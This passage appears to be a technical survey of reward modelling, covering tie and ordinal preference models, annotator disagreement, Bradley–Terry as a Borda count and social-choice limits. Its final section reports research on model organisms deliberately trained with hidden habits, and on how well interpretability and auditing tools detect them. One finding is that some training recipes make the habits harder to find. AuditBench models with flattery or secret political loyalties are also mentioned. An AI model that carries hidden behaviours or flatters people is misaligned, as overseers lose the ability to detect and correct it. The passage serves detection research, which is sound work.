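The parameter ν is greater than 1, and a tie gets the probability left over after a win for A and a win for B. If ν is 5, two equally good answers tie two thirds of the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video with this kind of tie parameter, set to 5. It reports that the plain Bradley–Terry model often produces sizeable reward gaps between tied videos, while the version with ties keeps those gaps near zero.

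*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several strengths of preference. Its ordinal model places thresholds along the range of possible gaps, and the probability of a verdict at least as strong as a given level is σ(gap − threshold). Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. With a gap of 2, the chance of at least "better" is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the chance of "much better" is σ(−1), or 27%. The difference, 35%, is the chance of exactly "better", which is the most likely verdict. Training learns the thresholds along with the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance how far apart the levels are.

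Afsharrad and colleagues criticise margins and scaling factors for lacking any model of how people choose a verdict, but this is only partly true of margins. In their model, the margin loss is the log loss for the preference being "at least this strong", with the thresholds fixed at 1, 2 and 3. It sets no upper limit, so it never penalises a reward model for predicting too large a gap between two answers when the preference is slight.

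One comparison tested the ordinal model against margins, scaling and a method that treats preference strength as a probability. It covered HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The main version of the ordinal model beat all three alternatives in 7 of the 12 combinations. It ranged from 4 points ahead of the best alternative to 4 points behind, with one seed per setting, so its advantage is uncertain. Scaling's advantage over margins is also in doubt, since scaling did better in five of six cases on RewardBench but only two of six on RM-Bench.

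The ordinal model also predicts how strong the preference is. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it got the exact level right 29.7% of the time and was within one level 72.5% of the time. Always predicting "no preference" would achieve about 22% and 55%, if these pairs resemble the rest of the dataset. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the other reward models after training, at most 16.1% of the predictions were exactly right, worse than always predicting "no preference". But they fitted those thresholds to the pairs the models had trained on. Gaps tend to be larger on training pairs, so the thresholds were probably too far apart for new ones. Fitting them to held-out pairs would make the comparison fairer.

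When the ordinal model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for a model trained with the regular loss. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as less confidence in wrong answers. However, their method penalizes large thresholds, which also keeps the scores small, while nothing in the regular loss fixes the scale. To compare confidence, we would have to divide each model's average gap on wrongly ranked pairs by the typical size of its gaps.

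Afsharrad and colleagues' model also does not match the data. They kept the roughly 2,000 pairs that round to zero, and the model treats a zero as a judgment that the answers are about equal, but HelpSteer2 annotators could not give that judgment. The zeros come from split votes, such as −1, −1 and 1. Some splits may reflect annotators who saw no difference and chose more or less at random, and others may reflect real differences in taste.

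RewardBench is a poor test of whether a model has learned how strongly one answer is preferred over another. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every training label one level up or down, which adds noise to the strengths but never reverses a preference. The ordinal model scored 84.6 after training on these labels, compared with 84.3 after training on the originals.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, propose measuring strength separately. They correlate the size of the true difference in value between two items with the size of the predicted difference, ignoring direction. A model can then do well on strength even if it gets some winners wrong. The measure requires known true values, so its exact form works only in simulations.

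Kaufmann and colleagues also infer the strength of a preference without asking annotators for it, using signals such as how quickly an annotator decided. They rank decision times only within groups, such as one annotator's decisions, because some people are slower than others. In simulations, their method matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data. Another signal they use is agreement between annotators. This would sometimes be misleading for HelpSteer2, because three annotators can all agree that one answer is only slightly better.

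### Why annotators disagree

The filter treats disagreement as noise. To find out what it removes, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes in HelpSteer2, including those on pairs left out of the published version. They also used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could declare a tie. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. For HelpSteer2, they worked out each annotator's preference from the difference between the two ratings, not from the forced comparison, so these are not exactly the disputes that the filter acts on.

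Three members of the team then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
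| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

Most of these causes are differences in what people want. A brief reply to a question about necklaces will suit some people and disappoint others, and neither group is wrong. The percentages are rough because each column covers only 50 pairs and the three readers agreed only moderately on the causes. HelpSteer2 has no disputes between refusals, at least partly because its creators excluded unsafe content.

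An ideal reward model would score two answers far apart when one is clearly better and close together when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models separate disputed pairs about as strongly as agreed ones. They tested whether a small gap in scores could identify the pairs on which annotators had strong opposing preferences. The AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49 for every Bradley–Terry model, slightly worse than guessing. The lowest value, 0.40 on MultiPref, came from Wang and colleagues' reward model, whose comparison data included only pairs with unanimous retained votes. Models trained on every individual vote did no better, so filtering can't be the whole explanation.

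Part of the difficulty is that a single gap has to represent two different situations. The gap should be zero when four people find two answers equally good, but also when two of them strongly prefer one answer and two strongly prefer the other. Even if a model predicted the votes perfectly, the gap would not distinguish these cases.

To separate them, Zhang and colleagues trained models that predict a range of opinion for each answer. One predicts an average score and a variance, and another predicts how many annotators would give each of the five ratings. An answer counts as divisive for the second model if both the lowest and the highest rating are likely. The AUROC rose to 0.62 on MultiPref with the first model and 0.65 on HelpSteer2 with the second, while accuracy at predicting preferences stayed about the same. The models still miss many disputes but do better than chance, so the text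 of the prompt and answers contains some information about whether people will disagree.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also replaces the single score with probabilities for a series of ratings. Its distributions can have two peaks, which the paper presents as a way to represent disagreement among annotators. But its basic training data consists of pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer, which do not directly show split votes. We would need individual votes to check whether the two peaks correspond to real groups of people.

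Language models that serve as judges have the same problem with disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues gave MultiPref pairs to a judge using the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The judge chose a winner for 73.8% of the disputed pairs and 73.1% of those annotators agreed on. When most annotators had rated a pair as a tie, it chose a winner only 42.6% of the time, so it can recognise some ties but doesn't treat disputed pairs like ties.

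This affects which chatbots do well on benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. For 21 of these prompts, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the answer that complied. In six cases a chatbot asked what an ambiguous request meant, and in five of them the judge preferred a chatbot that answered directly. Training a chatbot to ask for clarification would therefore lower its score, although many users might prefer to be asked.

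Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes behind both datasets. HelpSteer3 appears to include individual votes too, since a third-party copy, *dedup filtered HS3*, lists up to three individual preferences beside each overall one. With these votes, researchers can rebuild the labels using a majority vote, a different limit on spread or no filter, and measure how much each choice changes the reward model.

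## Many raters, one reward: what a Bradley–Terry model computes

HelpSteer2 merged several people's votes into one label per pair before training a reward model. Training on every individual vote also merges them, because a reward model gives each answer a single score. When raters disagree, training has to find a compromise between them. With the Bradley–Terry model, that compromise follows the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century.

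### The formula and the loss

The model turns the scores r of two answers, i and j, into the probability that a rater prefers i:

P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Suppose that for one prompt, a share pᵢⱼ of raters prefers answer i to answer j. If raters compare every pair equally often, the log loss over all their votes is proportional to

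L = −Σ pᵢⱼ log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The sum includes each pair twice, once for the raters who prefer i and once for those who prefer j.

### From the loss to the Borda count

The Borda count ranks options by their average win rate against the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on mixed votes ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and gives a short proof. The proof assumes that every answer has its own freely adjustable score, that raters compare all pairs equally often, and that there are enough votes to know each pᵢⱼ exactly.

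1. If we raise rᵢ slightly, the loss changes at the rate Σ [σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − pᵢⱼ], summed over all rivals j. This is the number of wins the model predicts for i minus the number it really gets.
2. At the lowest loss, this rate is zero for every answer. Each answer's predicted average win rate therefore equals its real one.
3. Suppose answer i has a higher score than answer k. The model then gives i a better chance than k against any third answer. In their direct comparison, it gives i more than 50% and k less. So i has the higher predicted average.
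4. Since predicted and real averages are equal, i also has the higher real average.

Training thus matches each answer's average but not necessarily the outcome of any particular pair. If an answer never loses, its score grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on large scores, and the result still holds.

### A majority for A, a higher score for B

Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A wins 60% of comparisons against B and 60% against C. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, so the average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. If we set B's score to 0, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about −0.31 for A and −1.55 for C.

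| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets A's average right, since 42% and 78% average to 60%. But every individual prediction is wrong, and the model predicts the wrong winner for A against B. More votes in the same proportions would not change this.

If we remove C, only the comparison between A and B remains. A's score is then 0.41 higher than B's, and the model correctly predicts that A is preferred 60% of the time. No rater has changed their mind, so the model's apparent preference for B came from including C, which nobody ranked first.

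Duplicates can have a similar effect. Developers often sample the answers that raters compare from a chatbot, which may produce several versions of the same answer. Suppose the pool contains four paraphrases of A and one copy each of B and C, and raters are evenly split between the paraphrases. Each paraphrase of A then wins 54% of its comparisons on average and B wins 52%, so A leads. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. A cluster of paraphrases then counts roughly as one answer, although someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

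Merging the votes into one majority label per pair also changes the winner. The training data then contain only "A beats B", "A beats C" and "B beats C", and the model ranks A first, whereas it ranks B first if every vote from the same raters is a training example. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers use majority labels, which leads to the Copeland rule, a ranking by the number of majority contests won. HelpSteer2's filtered labels are closer to majority labels than to individual votes.

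Raters can also exploit the Borda count. If the 60% group falsely ranked B last, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6. The group would need to know roughly how the others vote, so this matters mainly when raters have a stake in the outcome.

### Uneven and missing comparisons

Real preference data rarely satisfies the proof's assumptions. In the example, A overtakes B if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, so the balance of comparisons can decide the winner.

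HelpSteer2 has only two answers per prompt, so no third answer to the same prompt can change the result. The effect can still arise across prompts, because a reward model gives similar answers similar scores. If A, B and C are types of answer, such as a detailed reply, a short reply and a refusal, the model's score for each type depends on which types were in the training data and how often they appeared.

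Scores are also noisy when there are few comparisons. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with known true values and measured how well the estimated scores correlated with them. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to random pairs needed about 20,000 comparisons to match simple win counts from complete round-robins. A tournament that chose the most informative pairs used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to beat it.

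The simulated raters differed only by chance, so there was always one correct order. When raters have different tastes, choosing informative pairs could change the order. The most informative pair in this tournament is the one with the most uncertain outcome, which in the example is A against B. If a developer collected extra votes on that pair and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes without correcting for the imbalance, A could end up first.

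### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, or a lapse of judgment. The model has to average over this unobserved context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students, most of them from high-income families, on college admissions. Suppose information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, has a value of −1 for the 80% who don't need it and +10 for the other 20%. Its average value is 1.2, so including it would be better on average. But 80% of the votes go against it, and the reward model learns to prefer answers without it. If the information were worth only +2 to the low-income students, its average value would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be right, yet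 the votes would be identical. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Majority support for the better answer doesn't guarantee the right order either. In the earlier example, suppose the 60% group values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the 40% group values them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4. The majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair, but the model still ranks B first.

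The Borda count in effect replaces each person's value for an answer with its percentile among all the answers, then averages the percentiles. This limits the influence of people with strong feelings, which hurts the low-income students here but protects everyone else from a small group with extreme demands. A model trained on ratings with squared error, like some of those in the HelpSteer2 experiments, would instead learn the average rating. Comparisons give the same order as average values when raters differ only by random noise that is independent for each answer and has the same spread for all of them.

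To study hidden context in real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters judged half of its response pairs by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves, with no label showing which criterion applied to each pair. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

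| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful reply | Correct on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

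Mixing the criteria raised the rate from 3.7% to 25.1%. This shows that combining two objectives in one score can make a reward model favour harmful replies. It is weaker evidence for the Borda count, because many other compromises between the two objectives would also give a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%. The criterion was also only partly hidden, since a model can often predict from a harmful request that raters judged the answers by harmlessness.

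### Predicting a distribution of scores

The lower rows of the table show the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning. The reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and its loss when raters choose answer i over answer j is

−log Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. Both learn from ordinary comparisons, unlike the models in the previous section that learned a range of opinion from individual ratings.

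As with the disputed pairs in HelpSteer2, a single score gap can't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement, so the model must infer the spread from many pairs. If an answer beats good rivals and loses to poor ones more often than expected, a large spread s explains both. The loss treats the two answers' scores as independent, although the same rater judged both, so the fitted spread is approximate.

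In a synthetic test, the alternatives were numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, each was worth a to every rater. From 0.8 upwards, each was worth 2a to half of the raters and nothing to the rest. The average value is always a, so 0.9 is better on average than 0.7. But 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5 and 0.7 has a Borda count of 0.8, so the Borda count ranks 0.7 higher. The standard model's scores closely followed the Borda count. The distributional models correctly predicted a wide spread above 0.8.

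On HH-RLHF, the mean-and-variance model estimated that the text of the answers explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical model's estimates were lower, at 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, but both models gave the lowest share for the combined data, which indicates that it contained more hidden context.

The cautious rows rank each answer by the first percentile of its predicted distribution, so an answer ranks high only if its score is good even in a bad case. This cut the categorical model's preference for harmful replies from 32.1% to 13.4%. Without this step, both distributional models did somewhat worse than the standard one. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

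Caution is also a rule for combining preferences, and it nearly gives the least satisfied group a veto. A veto suits harmful requests, but it would not help with the Pell Grant. Even if the model learned the values −1 and +10 perfectly, the first percentile would be −1, and the chatbot would still leave the grant out.

### Scores that have to generalise

A real reward model's scores can't be set independently, because the model computes them all from text with one set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies how this constraint affects two basic requirements, or axioms, from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, the scores follow it. When each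 score can be set independently, the Bradley–Terry model satisfies the first requirement but not the second, as the example with A, B and C shows.

Ge and colleagues assume that each answer has fixed numerical features and that its score is a weighted sum of them. They prove that the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses can then violate both requirements. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure using a single rater and a limit on the size of the weights. In the version below, the features are detail and courtesy, and the rater's value for an answer is its courtesy plus half its detail.

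| Answer | Detail | Courtesy | Rater's value | Model's score (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The rater prefers answer 3 to answer 2, but the model scores it lower. Two of the three comparisons involve answer 1, which stands out for its detail, so the model can reduce its loss most by putting nearly all its weight on detail. Answers 2 and 3 differ so little that ranking them in the wrong order barely increases the loss. With several raters, the weights need no explicit limit, because larger weights increase the loss from the raters who disagree.

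Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can also occur with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. Changing the data can help. For weighted-sum scores, Pareto optimality holds if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space, though majority consistency can still fail. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighting of the loss that enforces both requirements, but in the latest version of their paper, Hollender and Kraiczy propose reweighting only as a direction for research.

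Another option is to replace the loss. Ge and colleagues designed a rule, Leximax Copeland, that satisfies both requirements. It ranks answers from the top down, choosing for each place the answer that wins the most majority contests, provided that a weighted sum can produce the ranking and no unanimous preference is overturned. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates the requirements less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

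These proofs rely on specially constructed cases, so they show that violations are possible but not how common they are. They also assume fixed features, while developers often train the features along with the score. Unanimity among hundreds of raters is rare, but Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the requirement matters more when the "raters" are a few written principles. A reward model could then give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

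### More features and circular votes

Dong and colleagues examine what happens as a reward model's features become more detailed. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The totals can form this cycle even if each rater's own ranking is consistent. To predict these votes, the model would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. Its best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

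A model with poor features may also predict 50% because it can't distinguish the answers. Dong and colleagues therefore divide the part of the loss that looks avoidable into loss from answers that the features don't distinguish and loss from votes that no set of scores can fit. As features become more detailed, the first part shrinks, but the second can grow because more circular preferences become visible. They observed this pattern in synthetic data and in people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The sum of the two parts was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

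A model with extra features can still produce the same scores as a simpler one, so its lowest achievable loss on the same votes can't be higher. That last result therefore doesn't show that detailed features are harmful in themselves. In the circular example, the total is 0.057 per pair whether the features distinguish all three answers or none. Any rise in the total must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or a restriction on the scores. Dividing the total is still useful because it shows how much of the error would remain with perfect features.

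### How much value votes can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how far a rule can fall short because votes don't record how strong preferences are. Halpern and colleagues summarise these results. Each rater gives each answer i a value uᵢ between 0 and 1, and prefers i to j with probability σ(η(uᵢ − uⱼ)), where a larger η means more consistent choices. Distortion is the highest possible average value divided by the average value the rule achieves, in the worst case that fits the votes. A distortion of 3 means the rule might achieve only a third of the highest possible average.

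With no limit on how far the chatbot may move from its starting point, the worst-case distortion of Bradley–Terry reward learning grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². When η is large, no rule that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot directly on pairwise preferences without a reward model, achieves that bound. These results cover the worst case, so we can't infer from them how much value a typical chatbot loses.

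More consistent raters allow greater distortion because their votes reveal less about how strong their preferences are. Inconsistent raters vote almost at random when their preference is weak and more predictably when it is strong, so the vote totals contain some information about strength. Perfectly consistent raters always vote for their favourite, however slight the preference.

Collecting more comparisons from each rater can also help. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person, unlike one, can reveal the mix of preferences.

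### Lotteries and proportional shares

A chatbot can give different people different answers. Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery. In the circular example, it would give each answer a third of the time. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that neither this method nor standard RLHF represents people in proportion to their numbers. If 50.1% of raters prefer one answer and 49.9% another, both methods choose the first every time. A random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and gives that person's favourite, would be proportional. The table applies these rules to the earlier example, in which 60% rank A over B over C and 40% rank B over C over A.

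| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Borda count (Bradley–Terry on every vote) | B |
| Copeland rule (Bradley–Terry on majority labels) | A |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | A |
| Random dictatorship | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
| Highest average value | Depends on how strongly each group feels |

Kim and colleagues' objection is strongest when training pushes the chatbot to the highest score. RLHF normally limits how far the chatbot moves from its starting point, so lower-scoring answers keep some probability. If there are only two answers and they start out equally likely, a suitable limit makes the chatbot give each in exact proportion to its votes. This doesn't extend to three answers. With the same limit and the example's scores, the chatbot gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%, although no rater ranks C first. With a limit one fifth as strong, B rises to 82%.

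Pairwise votes don't always contain enough information for exact proportionality. Suppose half of the raters rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, and B is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, every pair still splits 50 to 50, but B is now the favourite of half the raters. No method that uses only the pairwise totals can distinguish these cases.

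Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are compatible with the votes, and guarantee each group's favourite answer a probability of at least some fraction of that group's share. Their method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Another setting moves the result towards the answer that beats every rival by majority, but makes it less proportional. Proportional answers make sense for questions of taste, but on a factual question the chatbot would repeat a common mistake in proportion to the number of raters who believe it.

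### Why no rule meets every requirement

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some reasonable requirements for combining rankings are incompatible. A simpler version needs only three raters and three answers. Suppose we want a rule that produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and meets three requirements:

- It treats all raters alike and all answers alike.
- If everyone prefers one answer to another, it ranks that answer higher.
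- The order of two answers depends only on how raters vote between those two.

Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The first and third requirements mean that a two-to-one vote must have the same effect for every pair. If the majority's choice always ranks higher, the result is a circle rather than a ranking. If the minority's choice always ranks higher, the result is the same circle in reverse. So a two-to-one vote must produce a tie.

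Now suppose two raters rank A over B over C and the third ranks C over A over B. Everyone prefers A to B, so A must have a higher reward than B. But A and B each beat C by two votes to one, and a Bradley–Terry model can match both of those results only if A and B have the same reward. No set of rewards can therefore match all three comparisons.

Arrow's own theorem replaces equal treatment with the weaker requirement that no single rater decides everything. Every rule in this section involves a tradeoff. The Borda count violates the third requirement, so removing C can change the order of A and B. Maximal lotteries do not produce a single ranking. Averaging ratings avoids the contradiction because ratings contain more information than rankings, but it requires one rater's 4 to mean the same as another's.

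Since any voting rule must give up some desirable property, the Borda count is a reasonable choice. With free scores it respects unanimous preferences, and winning more votes never hurts an answer. It also favours answers that are widely acceptable. In the 60/40 example, everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of raters rank A last, so a developer who has to give everyone the same answer could sensibly choose B.

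The usual objection is that this favours bland answers. Among five answers, one that every rater ranks second has an average win rate of 0.75, while one that half the raters rank first and the other half rank last has only 0.5. Most developers would probably accept that result for medical advice, but for a poem or a joke the divisive answer may be the better choice.

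## What interpretability tools find when only the training method changes

In most of the earlier cases, changing the target also changed the model's behaviour, so if a probe found something in one model but not in another, the difference in behaviour could have been the reason. Researchers can reduce this problem by training several models in different ways until they all show the same habit about equally often, then checking whether interpretability tools find the habit in all of them.

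### Sixty-one models with a planted habit

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a known odd behaviour. Because they know the right answer, they can test whether a tool finds it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small language models one of three harmless habits:

- stating false facts about baking cakes, such as an oven temperature of 450°F instead of 350°F
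- favouring Italian dishes when the topic is food
- bringing up submarines when the topic is military

The study had 54 models in its first version, from July 2026, and 61 after an October revision. All of them come from two base models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. OLMo's training data is public, so the team could repeat the DPO stage of its training. They changed or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs so that the chosen answers in those pairs showed the habit, and they call this method integrated DPO.

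The other recipes take a finished model and train it further. One uses DPO on pairs in which only the chosen answer shows the habit. Another trains the model to imitate conversation transcripts that show the habit. A third uses synthetic documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that express it indirectly. The team ran each of these three with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, for seven recipes in total.

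The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until each model showed the habit about as often as the integrated model did. They measured this on 435 relevant prompts, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. In the main OLMo models, the rate was 23% to 31% for the cake facts, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines. Before this training, it was 3%, 3% and 21%. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the habit appeared in at most 1% of answers. The researchers left the submarine models trained on documents out of the main comparison because a language model could often guess the habit from their ordinary answers alone.

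The models match less closely on Italian food than they appear to. One favoured Italian dishes in 9.2% of answers and another in 14.5%. The rate before training was 3%, so it rose by 6.2 percentage points in the first model and 11.5 in the second, nearly twice as much.

### How the tools work

All the tools can use activation differences. To compute these, the researchers run the same text through the model organism and a reference model without the habit, usually a version from before DPO, and subtract one set of activations from the other.

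An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers insert the activation differences into the oracle and ask it what information they contain. A second language model, which isn't given the habit, tries to guess it from the oracle's descriptions.

Activation steering adds an enlarged copy of the average difference to the model's activations while it generates text. If the difference encodes the habit, the model may mention submarines in a bedtime story. A language model compares texts written with and without steering and guesses the habit. A judge then scores the guess from 1 to 5.

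The logit lens uses the model's own final step, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token. Applying this step to an activation difference shows which words the difference is most strongly associated with. The score is the total probability of the relevant words among the top 100, averaged over positions in the text. This test is easier than the other two because the judge that picks out the relevant words is told the habit.

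A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a short list of active features from a large dictionary, and many of the features have labels in plain English. The researchers counted how many active features were related to the habit, and estimated noise by having the judge for one habit score models that had a different habit. Only one of twelve models exceeded the noise level, with 0.062 against 0.057, so the October revision leaves sparse autoencoders out of its main results. Its fourth tool is the Jacobian lens, which is related to the logit lens. The team first fitted the Jacobian lens to each reference model using Wikipedia text.

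### Similar behaviour, different scores

In the July version, Szablewski and colleagues compared the models that were easiest and hardest to read for each habit and tool, ignoring scores below the noise level. The easiest scored between 1.2 and 20.4 times as high as the hardest. The table shows logit-lens scores for the OLMo models, using the best of three layers for each.

| Training recipe | Submarines | Italian food | Cake facts |
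|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.0020 |
| Later DPO, with unrelated data | 0.095 | 0.019 | 0.0003 |
| Later DPO | 0.208 | 0.009 | 0.0007 |
| Transcripts, with unrelated data | 0.162 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Transcripts | 0.687 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Documents, with unrelated data | – | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Documents | – | 0.0004 | 0.024 |

In the submarine column, the model trained only on transcripts scores 20 times as high as the integrated model. It mentions submarines slightly less often, in 75.2% of answers compared with 80.5%, so a stronger tendency to mention them can't explain its higher score.

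The ranking of the recipes also changes from column to column. Transcripts score highest for submarines but near the bottom for Italian food, and documents score highest for the cake facts. However, many of the small scores are no better than noise. The 0.024 for integrated DPO and Italian food comes from layer 7, where only submarine models exceeded the noise level. The ranking changes in the last two columns would therefore be weak evidence by themselves, but the team also found inconsistent rankings with the other tools.

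With activation oracles and steering, integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score for nearly every habit and base model. This matters because undesired behaviour in a commercial chatbot would probably arise during its normal training, not in a separate session devoted to one habit. Tests on the usual kind of model organism may therefore make the tools look better than they are.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also found that the training method matters. The researchers built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. But the researchers did not equalise how strongly the models showed each behaviour, which may explain some of the difference.

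### Changing the data or the base model

Adding unrelated data did not reliably hide the habit. With activation oracles, the added data lowered the score in four cases and raised it in two. In earlier experiments, another team had found a consistent drop, even with one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones.

The source of the training text had a more consistent effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained the first submarine models on answers they had rewritten from an existing preference dataset, and a second set of models on pairs written entirely by a language model. The second set of models was harder to read with every recipe and all three tools. The two models in that set that had later DPO mentioned submarines in about 81% of answers, compared with 75% and 78% for their counterparts in the first set, so a weaker habit does not explain the difference.

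Chance seems to have had little effect on the results. The team trained each cake model three times with the data in a different order, and the scores hardly changed. But this is a weak test, because the tools mostly failed on the cake models and low scores have little room to vary.

The recipes ranked similarly on two base models, OLMo and Gemma, in two of the four combinations of tool and habit, but not in the other two. The rankings were similar for submarines with activation oracles and for Italian food with steering.

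### What the comparison shows about targets

These experiments vary the training objective and the data, but not the clustering, threshold or voting rule that produces the targets. We therefore can't infer from them whether HuBERT would learn different internal representations with a different number of clusters, or whether a sepsis model would with a different onset rule.

Comparing transcripts with later DPO comes closest to testing a change of target, because the transcripts are the chosen answers from the DPO pairs. Transcript training teaches the model to reproduce an answer that mentions submarines, while DPO trains it to prefer that answer to a similar one without them. Without unrelated data, both submarine models mention submarines in about 75% of answers, but their logit-lens scores are 0.687 and 0.208.

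Even in this study, the models differed in more than their training target. To reach the same strength of behaviour, the transcript model needed 1,040 examples and the DPO model needed 368 pairs. The integrated model saw about 7,000 submarine pairs, mixed in with hundreds of thousands of others, at a quarter of the learning rate. The study could not match both the behaviour and the amount of training, so it compares whole training recipes.

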